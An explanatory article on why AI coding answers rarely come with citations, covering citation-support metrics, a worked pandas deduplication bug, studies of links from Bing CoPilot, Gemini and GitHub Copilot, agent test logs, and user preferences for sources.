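# Why coding answers rarely come with citations, and how to evaluate whole responses instead of single claims

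## What a cited answer, a claim and a coding answer are

Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers whether or not the answers are true. One way to make those answers checkable is to add citations, which are links or markers beside a sentence that lead to a page or passage where a reader can confirm it. Researchers evaluate cited answers by splitting them into statements, checking each statement against its source, and counting how many are supported. When a user asks a coding assistant for a program or a change to one, the assistant returns newly written code and some explanation, usually with no source for the code. A grader can check the sentences that have sources, judge the answer as a whole, or run the code.

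### Citations and support

A source supports a statement when someone who reads only the source could conclude that the statement is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this into an intuitive test. Annotators put "According to P" in front of the statement, where P is the source, and ask whether an ordinary reader would agree. In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month his first solo album came out (November 1968). The paragraph supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album appeared because, although it doesn't give his age, the reader can work it out from the dates. A statement that passes the test can still be false, because the source may be wrong, and the paper leaves the quality of sources to other measures.

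Only a declarative sentence that makes sense on its own can pass, so a question cannot. A fragment can pass if the question it answers implies a full sentence. If the user asks how old Harrison was and the system replies "25 years old", the annotator tests the sentence "Harrison was 25 years old".

In a citation-supported answer, every statement cites a source that a reader can open and that supports the statement. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang's audit of four search assistants in early 2023, introduced two measures of how close an answer comes to this. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Precision is included because an answer could raise its recall by adding citations indiscriminately.

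Liu and colleagues give a three-sentence answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. The first sentence says the telescope is meant to look inside the dusty clouds where stars and planets form, and it has no citation. The second says Webb took the first direct image of an exoplanet and a picture of the Pillars of Creation. It cites a NASA page about Webb confirming an exoplanet, which does not support the sentence, and a CNN page about the Pillars, which supports half of it. The third describes a plan to study the next object that arrives from interstellar space, and it cites another NASA page, which fully supports it. Recall is one in three because only the third sentence is fully supported. Precision is also one in three because only the last of the three citations counts, and the CNN page's partial support is not enough here.

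It could have earned something. The formula is

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{part}}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of citations in the answer, $T_{\text{full}}$ counts those that fully support their statement, and $T_{\text{part}}$ counts partial supporters, but only where the citations jointly prove the statement and none of them does so alone. Liu and colleagues use a sentence that credits cycling with better heart health and lower cholesterol. One page covers the heart, the other the cholesterol, and both count.

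Other researchers use the same two names for slightly different quantities, which makes scores hard to compare across papers. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, replaced the human annotators with an entailment model, a model that decides whether one text implies another. They reject a citation if it cannot support the statement alone and the remaining citations manage without it. Now add a third page to the cycling sentence, again about cholesterol. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues all three pages count. Under the rule of Gao and colleagues both cholesterol pages fail, because the sentence survives the loss of either one, and precision drops from three in three to one in three. (They acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support.)

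*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, instead uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. A factual sentence without a citation scores zero on recall, much as before. For precision, the judge only has to find that a cited snippet supports some of the statement's key points. The CNN page would meet that standard, and the telescope answer would score at least two in three.

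In the 2023 audit, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences on average, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Newer systems mostly do better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) relays results from an evaluation framework named FACT, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also relays results from a harder test of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search assistant Perplexity, on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

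Some of the remaining citation problems arise when an answer depends on several documents. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly, and measured how much of the known evidence it cited. GPT-5.2 always cited the right document when the answer appeared word for word in a single document, but it cited 87% of the evidence when the answer required a chain of two to four documents.

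### Claims and whole responses

A sentence can be too large a unit to evaluate. For example, the second sentence of the telescope answer makes one claim about an exoplanet and another about a nebula, with different evidence for each. An atomic claim is a short statement from a response that a reader can judge true or false by itself. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for short biographies and found an average of about 4.4 such claims per sentence. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the claims but not others.

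In claim-by-claim checking, an evaluator splits a response into atomic claims, checks each against evidence and combines the verdicts into a score. The usual score is claim precision, the share of the extracted claims that the evidence supports. Unlike citation recall, it works on responses without citations, because the evaluator can supply the evidence. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia, and they define their score by whether the chosen source supports each claim, not by whether the claim is true.

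Whole-response judging, or holistic judging, gives one verdict or score to the complete response. A person or an LLM judge can do either kind of checking. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) builds both kinds of judge from the same models. The atomic judge lists the claims in an answer and looks for each in a reference answer. The holistic judge is told not to break the answer up, and judges it using a rubric, a written list of criteria, which here covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail. Completeness is how much of what the user asked for, or of what a reference answer contains, the response delivers. Zhang points out that a list of the answer's own claims doesn't include anything the answer left out.

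Some sentences need no source, but researchers disagree about which. Liu and colleagues want a source for every statement about the external world, including "The Pope is Catholic", and exempt little more than a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) exempts more. It leaves three kinds of sentence out of the citation score, marking them as not applicable because they have no retrieved source behind them. These are sentences that restate the user's question, conclusions drawn from earlier lines of the same answer (for example, the calories in an Oreo without its filling), and facts the model supplies from memory. Leaving them out seems harmless in the paper's collection of answers to factual questions, because annotators traced 87% of the statements to retrieved passages.

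### A coding answer, taken apart

Take an invented case. A user has a table of customers in pandas, a Python library for working with tables. Some customers appear more than once. The user asks an assistant to remove the duplicate rows and keep the latest record for each email address. The assistant replies with two lines of code:

```python
customers = customers.sort_values("updated_at")
customers = customers.drop_duplicates(subset="email", keep="first")
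```

Under the code, it adds three sentences of explanation. `sort_values` sorts in ascending order by default. The `subset` argument makes pandas compare only the email column when checking for duplicates. `keep="first"` keeps the first row of each set of duplicates and drops the others.

There are four different things in this answer, and they stand in different relations to any source.

The first is the code. Two lines of Python are instructions, which are neither true nor false, so it makes no sense to put "According to P" before them. One can ask where code came from, but a line copied faithfully from a respected project may still be wrong for this user.

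The second part of the answer is general statements about the library, and citations work for these as they do in the George Harrison example. The pandas reference page for `sort_values` gives `True` as the default value of `ascending`. The page for `drop_duplicates` describes `subset` as the columns to consider "for identifying duplicates", and the effect of `keep="first"` as "Drop duplicates except for the first occurrence." These pages support all three sentences of the explanation, at least for current versions of the library. An old page for `drop_duplicates` lists an argument named `take_last` instead of `keep`, so it would not support the third sentence.

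The third kind of statement is about the user's own files. The answer assumes that the table has a column named `updated_at` and that it records when each row last changed. The user's own data can confirm this, but no public page could. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (Arafat, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about existing code and cites a file and a range of lines, such as lines 498 to 512 of `routing/map.py`. An automatic check tests whether the cited lines overlap with code the system retrieved. This catches fabricated citations, such as one to lines 800 to 850 of a file that ends at line 664. It doesn't establish that the cited lines support the answer, because a citation to irrelevant lines would pass if the system had retrieved them.

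The last part is the claim that the code does what the user asked. The assistant never wrote this claim down, but a block of code given in reply to a request is a fragment, much as "25 years old" is, and the request supplies the rest. The full declarative sentence is *these two lines remove the duplicate customers and keep the latest record for each email*. It is false, and two rows of data are enough to show that.

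| email | city | updated_at | with `keep="first"` | with `keep="last"` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ana@example.com | Porto | 2024-03-01 | kept | dropped |
| ana@example.com | Lisbon | 2026-02-15 | dropped | kept |

Ascending order puts the oldest date first, so `keep="first"` keeps Ana's record from 2024 and discards the one from 2026. The user asked for each customer's latest record but gets the oldest. Changing the argument to `keep="last"` fixes this.

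Each sentence of the explanation is true, and a reader who combines the first and third can work out that the code keeps the oldest record. But a checker who checks each sentence separately against the documentation finds nothing to correct. If each sentence were followed by a link to the right page, the explanation would score 100% on both citation recall and citation precision. Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish a response failure, where the answer is wrong and no combination of sources could support it, from a citation failure, where the answer is right but the citations are incomplete. This case doesn't fit either category well, because every written sentence has a good source but the answer is wrong in a part it leaves unstated.

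Running the code reveals the error at once. An execution test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. The pandas page for `drop_duplicates` has an example that anyone can use as a small test. It gives a table of ramen ratings with rows numbered 0 to 4, a call that keeps the last row for each brand and style, and the printed result, which is rows 1, 2 and 4. For Ana's two rows, somebody has to supply the expected result from the user's request, because the documentation doesn't cover which record this user wanted.

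The user's request may not cover every case. According to the `sort_values` page, rows with a missing value go to the end by default, so if Ana had a third record with no date, the repaired code would keep that one. Whether an undated record can count as the latest depends on what the user meant.

Xu and colleagues mark conclusions that a model draws for itself as not applicable. Doing the same with the unstated claim would remove it from the citation score. About an eighth of the sentences in a set of factual answers were exempt, but in the customer answer, the exempt claim is the one the user cares about. Why does this claim have no source when the sentences around it do, and how should an evaluator grade it?

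## Why code can rarely be backed by a source

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, ran into this problem while testing chat models for invented facts. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, and with every question they told the model to cite its sources inline. For law, research and medicine they checked the answers one claim at a time, following the citations to the full text. For the 200 coding questions, "where citations are typically unavailable", they judged each response as a whole, looking for packages, imports and function calls that don't exist. (The customer answer would pass, because both pandas functions are real. Fan and colleagues treat errors of reasoning as a separate kind of failure.)

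Coding answers rarely include citations for several reasons. Some apply to any newly written program, while others come from how developers have built and trained assistants so far and could change.

### The program is new

Suppose a shop owner asks for a script that renames scanned invoices by supplier and date. The assistant writes forty lines of new code, so nobody can have already published a page confirming that it works.

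But not every request is so specific. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues, 2025) starts from a public collection of coding tasks, such as "aes encryption" and "parse command line arguments", in six programming languages. For 278 of the 573 combinations of task and language, the collection's creators had found at least one snippet on the web that addressed the task. If an assistant copies such a snippet unchanged, and the page explains what the snippet does, the page can support a claim about the snippet.

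A better objection is that a source can support a claim about a program without mentioning the program. A reader could work out George Harrison's age from two dates. Similarly, someone who knows what the user's table contains could work out from the two pandas reference pages that the repaired customer code keeps the latest dated record, so the pages support that claim.

But working out Harrison's age takes one subtraction, while working through the invoice script means following forty lines, each of which can change what the next one receives. A reader who gets to the end has in effect checked the program by reasoning about it. People use citations to avoid that work, so although the support exists in principle, hardly anyone could use it as a citation for a program of any length.

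### Correctness depends on the user's request and files

A company's order file contains dates such as 03/04/2025, and an employee asks for the orders sorted by date. The assistant reads each date like this:

```python
datetime.strptime(text, "%d/%m/%Y")
```

The line is right only if the company writes the day before the month. The Python documentation for `%d` and `%m` is accurate either way, so it can't show whether the line is right. A reader can learn which order the company uses only from its own files or from someone who works there.

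A private file can still be a source, because the person checking the answer can open it. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) based a test on this idea. They took real bug fixes from SWE-bench, a collection of GitHub issues and their solutions, and planted small errors in about half of them. A detector had to mark the exact characters that the evidence did not support. The evidence was the user's request, the repository before the fix, and descriptions of any outside library functions the code used. Comparing the code with the request is mostly how wrong logic and unrequested behaviour are found, while comparing it with the repository and the libraries reveals invented names. In `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, for instance, the detector should mark only `set_active_device`, because that name is made up and the rest of the call is sound.

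A correct fix often calls helper functions from other files. If the evidence leaves those files out, a judge can't tell a real function name from an invented one, so Kovács and colleagues added the missing definitions. They then scored each judge on the overlap between the characters it marked as wrong and those that were wrong, where 1 is perfect. The large language models they tested without special training still reached at most 0.22, while a much smaller model they trained for the task reached 0.60.

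Real mistakes may be even harder to detect than the planted ones. Each planted error was a small edit to an otherwise correct fix, but a fix that takes the wrong approach from the start may have no single wrong phrase to mark. And if neither the request nor the files show whether the company writes the day or the month first, a detector has nothing to compare the code with.

### Running the code beats reading about it

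A programmer can find out whether a function works by calling it, but has to rely on a record that somebody else made to find out George Harrison's birthday.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

`is_leap(1900)` returns `True`, and 1900 was not a leap year. No endorsement from a textbook or an experienced programmer would outweigh that result.

Proof is the other direct way to check code. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) uses formal verification (mathematical proof) to check an agent's answers to questions such as "Does this change fix the bug?" A proof can cover more inputs than anyone would have time to run.

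A run or a proof produces a document that an assistant can cite, as some coding products do with their test logs. A log is a good source for a claim about the run, such as that `is_leap` gave the right answers for 2023 and 2024, but the broader claim that the function works is still false. A proof covers more, but it shows that the code meets a formal specification, which somebody had to write from what the user asked for.

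### Where code came from is a different question

When an assistant puts a link beside a block of code, the link often leads to similar code. This shows where the code came from, but not whether it suits the user's task. Suppose an assistant copies a retry loop, which resends any request that gets no reply, from a respected networking library. The library uses the loop to fetch web pages, where a second attempt does no harm. The user wraps it around a function that charges a credit card, the bank is slow to confirm, and the customer pays twice, even though the link is accurate. Other code, such as a script written for one user's invoices, may work perfectly and have no source to link to.

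Bifolco and colleagues treated the two questions separately when they studied the assistants Bing CoPilot and Gemini. To judge whether a snippet probably came from a linked page, their annotators compared the structure of the code and especially names and literal values that could tie it to that page. They also checked by hand that the snippet did what the query asked. They excluded snippets so simple that similar code could appear on the web by chance. They might well have excluded the two-line customer answer, since code that short and common has no particular origin to find.

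People have good reasons to want provenance anyway. Bifolco and colleagues name trust and licensing. A developer who copies from a forum can look at the author's reputation and the votes on the post, and one who copies from an open-source project needs to know its licence terms. (The links from both assistants were unreliable enough for the researchers to speak of "provenance debt".)

A good track record, like the retry loop's, makes code more likely to work because other people have had time to run into its bugs. But they ran into them in their own programs, so the code could still fail in a different one.

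### Documentation mostly describes the parts

Take a line from an online shop:

```python
charge(customer, get_price(item))
```

According to the shop's documentation, `get_price` returns an amount in cents and `charge` expects an amount in euros. Both functions work as documented, but the assistant's line passes the price from one to the other without converting it, so it charges 1,999 euros for an item that costs 19.99. A reference page usually covers one function at a time, so the reader has to infer the mistake from the two descriptions.

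Tutorials and forum answers often cover combinations of tools. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) matches 1,318 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, each with an accepted answer, to 134 open-source Java projects. In one question, a developer gets an error when inserting data into a Cassandra database from a server built with the DropWizard framework, so a good answer has to deal with both products and how they interact. That answer could be a reasonable source for the next person with the same error.

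Acceptance is weak evidence, though. It shows that the answer satisfied the person who asked, and Alebachew and colleagues use it as a stand-in for correctness without verifying the answers. They also note that answers go out of date as the software changes, and that official documentation is often outdated too. An assistant can deal with outdated sources by citing a fixed version, as Kovács and colleagues did when they looked up each definition in the repository as it stood at the time of the bug. Citing a fixed version doesn't help with `charge` and `get_price`, because the page is current and the problem is a combination that only this shop uses.

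### Models keep no record of their sources

A model can write an encryption function from patterns it learned in training, without looking anything up. When Bifolco and colleagues asked Gemini for the sources of its code, they often got replies such as "The code snippet I provided is written by me". Asking where to find more information worked better. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, gave no links even when asked.

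The opinion piece *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2023) traces the lack of citations to how models are trained. Developers normally train models on text without its source, so nothing connects what a model learned to the page it came from. The paper proposes including source information in the training text so that a model can produce a statement and its citation together.

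They also suggest that an output needs a citation if it is meant to be objectively true and its source isn't obvious from the input. Their table applies this rule to eight tasks, such as translation and question answering, but not to code. Under this rule, the claim that a program works seems to need a citation. But their proposed model could only point to its training data, which for newly written code again shows provenance, not whether the program works.

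Answering from memory is the cause that explains least about code in particular. A model that answers a history question from memory also lacks a source, and a search tool can find one afterwards. A coding assistant with a search tool can likewise look up and cite documentation, but it can't find a page showing that the new program does what it is supposed to do.

### Cited-answer datasets began with factual questions

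Early systems for answering with citations learned from material with very little code. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained *WebGPT*, a version of GPT-3, to browse the web and answer with references. Of the 6,209 human demonstrations of the task, 5,711 used questions from ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". ELI5 also supplied the questions for 21,068 of the 21,548 comparisons in which people chose between two answers. The remaining questions came from trivia, school science, fact-checking exercises and a small hand-written set.

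Raters in that project judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge backed each claim, and they did not have to do their own research. This standard works for an explanation of why some words count as rude, but a rater applying it would have no basis for approving a new program.

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a model named GopherCite to attach a word-for-word quotation to its answer. They used ELI5, whose questions call for explanations, and three sets of mostly short factual questions (Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA). Human raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported on a selection of Natural Questions, and 67% on a selection from ELI5. So answers were already harder to support when they required more than looking up a fact.

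ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues, takes 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One is again ELI5. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, and QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists, such as the films in which Gong Li appears. Gao and colleagues wanted factual questions because references matter for such questions. None of the three projects lists a coding dataset among its sources. Some ELI5 questions may be about computers, but people ask them to get an explanation, not a program.

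Some recent work on citations uses the same kind of question. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) uses ASQA, a biomedical dataset and expert questions from 32 fields. *HalluHard* does include coding and calls for citations there, but its graders don't check the coding answers against them.

Cited answers about code have come from datasets of questions about repositories. The instructions for writing reference answers in *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) require at least three pieces of evidence from the code, each a specific fact tied to a file and a function. Those in *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) require file paths and line ranges. Both datasets ask for explanations of existing code, not for new programs with sources showing that they work. Given the cases above, it is hard to see what such a source would be. The lack of such examples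 in the data may therefore be more a result of the difficulty of citing sources for code than a cause of it.

### What a coding answer can cite

Much of what surrounds the code in an answer does have good sources.

| Statement | Source that can support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A library function behaves in a certain way | The reference page for the installed version | Whether this program needs that behaviour |
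| A file format or protocol has a certain rule | The published standard | Whether the code follows the rule |
| A package version has a known security flaw | The security advisory | Whether the program uses the flawed part |
| The user's existing code does something | The file and lines, in a fixed version of the repository | Whether the new code fits in with it |
| Certain tests passed | The record of the test run | Inputs that the tests did not include |

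If an answer gives a security flaw as the reason for upgrading a package, an evaluator can reasonably expect the assistant to link to the advisory.

### Questions about existing code

A coding question such as "Where does this project check passwords?" can be answered with a citation because the evidence is already in the code. *RepoProbe* (2026) separates such questions, which an agent answers by explaining a codebase, from repair tasks, where the agent changes the codebase and success depends on passing tests or satisfying the request. A user who wants to know why the login page fails, and wants it fixed, is asking for both. The agent can cite lines from the repository to support its diagnosis, but the repair has to be checked by running the code.

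Some questions about code are easier to answer with a citation than others. One example in *SWE-QA* (2025) is where a plotting class converts coordinates before it computes the ends of a line, which a file and line range can answer completely. Another is why the checks in the `guess_filename` function prevent security problems. The code shows what the checks do, but the reader also has to know what an attacker might try.

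Reported citation accuracy depends heavily on how researchers define it. Arafat reports 92% for his citation system on 180 questions about Python repositories, meaning that 92% of responses had at least one citation that overlapped the retrieved code. In 32% of those responses, the model had not cited anything in the required form, so the system appended a reference to its top search result. The results for the 112 questions that needed evidence from several files are more informative. Searching by text alone found the complete evidence for 58% of these questions, and following the import statements that connect files raised this to 82%.

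*VulContextBench* (2026) sets a stricter test by comparing the code that coding agents cite when investigating security flaws with code already annotated as relevant. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines how much of the cited code is relevant with how much of the relevant code the agent cites. When only the choice of files counted, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.687 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.679. When the code cited within functions and similar blocks also counted, GPT-5.5 fell to 0.372 and Gemini to 0.199. A user who follows these references will often open the right file and then have to search it for the relevant code.

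The agents also left out code that they had read. One model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, viewed 86.3% of the annotated lines during its search but cited only 12.9% of them in its report. All seven models in the test found the code that introduced a flaw more reliably than the supporting evidence, such as the code that shows whether an attacker can reach the flaw. That evidence matters to the user because a flaw that nobody can reach is much less urgent.

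*RepoNav* (2026) reports a similar result for seven models on a different benchmark. They often found the right file but missed the right function. Grouping the search results by file narrowed the gap between the two. Models have the same trouble with ordinary prose. When Yeginbergen and colleagues prompted a small model, Qwen3-8B, to cite biomedical documents, it scored 58 out of 100 for choosing the right documents and 6 for quoting the right passage.

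An answer with an exact reference can still be wrong. Alebachew and colleagues tested two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on 482 of their Stack Overflow questions. The models were about 58% accurate without help and about 64% accurate with the best retrieval method, which followed the structure of the code. High scores often came from answers that repeated a Stack Overflow post word for word, and the models did worse on questions posted after their training data ended. Newer models may well score higher, but any benchmark built from public forum posts has the same weakness.

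## What assistants link to when they write code, and how users respond

When Bifolco and colleagues asked Bing CoPilot for Java code that posts data to a web server, it returned 18 links along with the code. Five led to Java code for the task, and six led to code for the same task in other programming languages. Gemini gave three links for the same request, and one led to suitable Java code.

The researchers gave Bing CoPilot and Gemini the 278 combinations of task and language for which their task collection, CodeSearchNet, had a known solution on the web. Bing CoPilot added links without being asked, but for 140 of the queries the researchers had to ask Gemini where to find more information. They got no links from ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, or the open models Llama 3 and Code Llama.

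After setting aside trivial code, they had 243 snippets from Bing CoPilot and 194 from Gemini, with 1,520 links between them. Two people read each link and judged whether the page dealt with the task and whether the assistant's code probably came from it. Adding up the paper's results for the six languages gives these totals:

| | Bing CoPilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 175 | 173 |
| Queries with at least one link to matching code | 115 (66%) | 11 (6%) |
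| Links | 1,006 | 514 |
| Links to matching code | 213 (21%) | 14 (3%) |
| Links about the task, in the right language | 565 (56%) | 168 (33%) |
| Links about the task, in another language | 105 (10%) | 18 (4%) |
| Links unrelated to the task | 117 (12%) | 170 (33%) |
| Dead links and pages without code | 219 (22%) | 158 (31%) |

Bing CoPilot usually gave at least one link to matching code, although most of its links led elsewhere. The share of queries with a matching link ranged from 48% for Java to 84% for PHP. Gemini's share ranged from 0% for Ruby to 14% for Go, which was one query out of seven.

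The paper's abstract gives the share of relevant links as 66% for Bing CoPilot and 28% for Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with these totals. The 66% fits the share of Bing CoPilot queries that had a link to matching code, and it is close to the 67% of links that dealt with the task in any language. The corresponding figures for Gemini are 6% and 36%. Neither is 28%, so the counts are safer to use than the abstract.

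Gemini's links could be useful even when they didn't match its code. Of its 81 links for PHP queries, 47 went to php.net, the language's official site. Official documentation mostly explains syntax and rarely contains a complete program, so it seldom matches generated code. It accounted for only 7 of Bing CoPilot's 213 matching links and 3 of Gemini's 14. But it can support a statement about what a function does, as the pandas pages did for the customer answer. Bifolco and colleagues were looking for the origin of the code, and their annotators didn't score links for that kind of support. A more serious problem is that a third of Gemini's links, and almost half of those for Python, had nothing to do with the task.

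Deciding whether code matched a linked page took some judgement. For a request about case-insensitive text search, a clone detector (a program that looks for copied code) reported 100% overlap with a linked page, but the annotators rejected the match because some names, values and comments were different. For a request to list all permutations of a list, the detector found no overlap because the linked tutorial explained its program piece by piece. The clearest match was a Python snippet that still contained a web address from the tutorial site GeeksforGeeks, and one of the links beside it led to identical code on that site.

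According to the researchers, both assistants look for links after they have written the code, so a link doesn't show what the model drew on. In a small trial of 30 queries per assistant, the researchers asked each assistant which of the linked pages had the most similar code. Bing CoPilot never picked a page that matched, and Gemini did so four times. The code on some pages may itself have come from a language model, since 29 of them were updated after the models' latest versions came out.

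The chosen queries probably make the results look better than they would in everyday use. "AES encryption" has many public solutions, while a request to change one company's invoice script has none. Even so, none of the links led to the solutions already in CodeSearchNet. The percentages also describe two products that are now old. Bing CoPilot ran on GPT-4, and the researchers published their data in August 2024. They asked each question only once.

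The gap between links about the task and links to matching code may persist even if the percentages change, because an assistant that searches for the user's question will find pages about the question. To find the origin of the code, it has to search for the code. *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for GitHub Copilot that follows this approach more closely. A language model with web search collects candidate pages, and the tool then drops those whose code isn't similar to the generated code. It also shows the licence when it can find one. The published results are preliminary.

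### Code references in GitHub Copilot

GitHub has built a search for matching code into Copilot. It announced the plan in *Preview* (2022), saying that developers who see where else a piece of code appears might find documentation, give credit, or decide to depend on the original project. It also predicted that they would "almost certainly gain confidence that this fragment is appropriate to use in their project". A private test of the feature opened in August 2023 (GitHub, 2023). When GitHub later made it generally available, developers could either block suggestions that match public code or see them with a notice giving the file and its licence.

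GitHub says Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of the public repositories on GitHub. When it finds a match, it gives the user the file's address and the name of the licence, if there is one. If a suggestion appears while the user is typing, Copilot checks it only after the user accepts it unchanged. In the chat, a line below the answer links to the matches.

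Copilot's suggestions typically match code in GitHub's index of public repositories less than one percent of the time, so most come without a reference. Code without a reference may still be copied, because the index leaves out private repositories and everything outside GitHub. It may also lack recent code, because GitHub refreshes it only every few months.

A match may not reveal the code's origin either. GitHub suggests testing the feature by asking Copilot for FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that replaces some numbers in a list with words. Many people have written nearly the same solution. One of the sample logs lists two files with similar code, one with no licence that GitHub could identify and one under GPL-3.0, which sets conditions on sharing the code. The log doesn't show whether the suggestion came from either file, so users can't tell from it whether those conditions apply. The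 annotators in the study of Bing CoPilot and Gemini would probably have set FizzBuzz aside as trivial.

A code reference shows that similar code exists in a particular public file, and identifies the file's licence if GitHub could find one. This helps a company keep certain licences out of its product. GitHub's prediction about confidence goes further than the evidence. A match doesn't show that the code suits the user's project, as the retry loop that charged a customer twice illustrates.

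### Web pages and test logs

Coding agents can offer a different kind of citation because they run commands as they work. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* describes an agent that works in an isolated environment, where it edits a user's code and can run the code's tests. When it finishes, it cites terminal logs (the commands it ran and their output) and test output so the user can trace what it did. According to OpenAI's *o3 o4 mini Codex system card addendum*, OpenAI trained the model to give these citations. That training goal doesn't establish how often the citations are correct or complete.

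The addendum also describes an environment without internet access after setup. An agent there can cite the user's files and its own test runs, but it can't look up a web page. OpenAI has since added web search, and in January 2026 it turned search on by default for tasks Codex runs on the user's computer. By default, the results come from an index OpenAI maintains, so the page a user opens may differ from the version the agent saw.

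If an agent reads a page before it writes code, the page may have influenced the code. No one could assume even that about the pages Bing CoPilot linked to. The user still has to open the page the agent read to check whether it supports anything in the answer.

A log is better evidence about the program, but, as with `is_leap`, it covers only the inputs the agent tried. If an agent tests the faulty customer code on two customers with different email addresses, the log will show a pass because the test included no duplicate. An agent may also edit the code after its last test run, in which case the log is for a version the user didn't receive. A reviewer who opens a cited log should therefore check the inputs and expected results as well as the word "passed", and whether the run came after the final edit.

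### What people want sources for

Developers noticed the lack of sources early. Li, Mynatt and colleagues (2023), in *Always Nice and Confident, Sometimes Wrong*, collected 1,758 Reddit posts about programming with ChatGPT from its first five months. They analysed 100 of the most popular posts and another 100 chosen at random, with the comments on the popular ones. Developers complained that answers often had no links to documentation and that ChatGPT sometimes made documentation up. It also invented libraries and commands, so developers had to verify each piece of an answer themselves, and one wrote that "ChatGPT only helps if you can judge whether its answer is correct".

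The same person contrasted this with a Stack Overflow answer with 50 upvotes, which "you know" is correct. Upvotes don't guarantee that an answer is correct, but they do show that other people found it useful. Other posters preferred ChatGPT because it replied in seconds and didn't scold them for asking basic questions. Li and colleagues studied what kinds of experience developers had, and their method can't show how common each complaint was. The posts are also from before May 2023, and today's assistants can search for documentation.

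People outside programming have similar concerns when the stakes are high. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) reports a survey of 200 people, who preferred search engines to chatbots without citations for high-stakes questions, but preferred chatbots for lower-stakes research. People then rated answers that ranged from word-for-word excerpts, through paraphrases, to free rewriting with added information. They rated the freer answers up to 200% more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to half, and checking the citations took up to three times as long.

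The four kinds of question in that experiment did not include requests for code. A new program would presumably belong at the free end of the range, since it combines the model's knowledge into something that no source contains. If so, users have good reason to like such answers but also have the most work to do to check them.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) showed 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which one in each pair should get a citation. People chose medical sentences over every other category, from 57% of the time against sentences full of jargon to 76% against vague ones. They chose sentences containing a number 62% of the time.

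The eleven language models in the study made the same choice as the person at most 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This result is hard to judge because only one person rated each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. Nearly all the models were more likely than people to pick sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked "citation needed", and less likely to pick sentences with numbers or personal names. None of the sentences were about code. If the preference for medical claims reflects the harm a mistake could do, users might want a source for a security warning more than for a remark about sorting order, but this is an untested guess.

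### Citations and votes

Saying that an answer needs a source is different from checking a source that is there. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where two anonymous models with web search answered the same question and the user could vote for the better answer. In seven weeks, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from people in 136 countries.

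To see what went along with winning, they used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of paired contests into scores. In simplified form,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta d)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, $d$ is the difference between their answers on some feature, such as the number of citations, and $\beta$ is the coefficient that measures how strongly the feature goes along with votes. A coefficient of zero would mean that the feature has no association with winning. The researchers put the differences on a normalised scale, so one unit of $d$ is not the same as one extra citation.

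Answers with more citations tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.209 for the number of citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported their claim and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit lead in either kind would correspond to a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted their claim had no significant association with votes, perhaps because users noticed some of them or because there were too few to measure.

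The results are consistent with users rewarding links without reading them, but Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational, and there are other possible explanations. An answer that covers more ground makes more claims, and so tends to have more citations of every kind, good and bad. Users may have been voting for the coverage. Longer answers did win more often, with a coefficient of 0.334. The label "irrelevant" also covers a range of faults, from invented connections to claims that differ only slightly from the cited page, and a user could reasonably forgive the slight ones.

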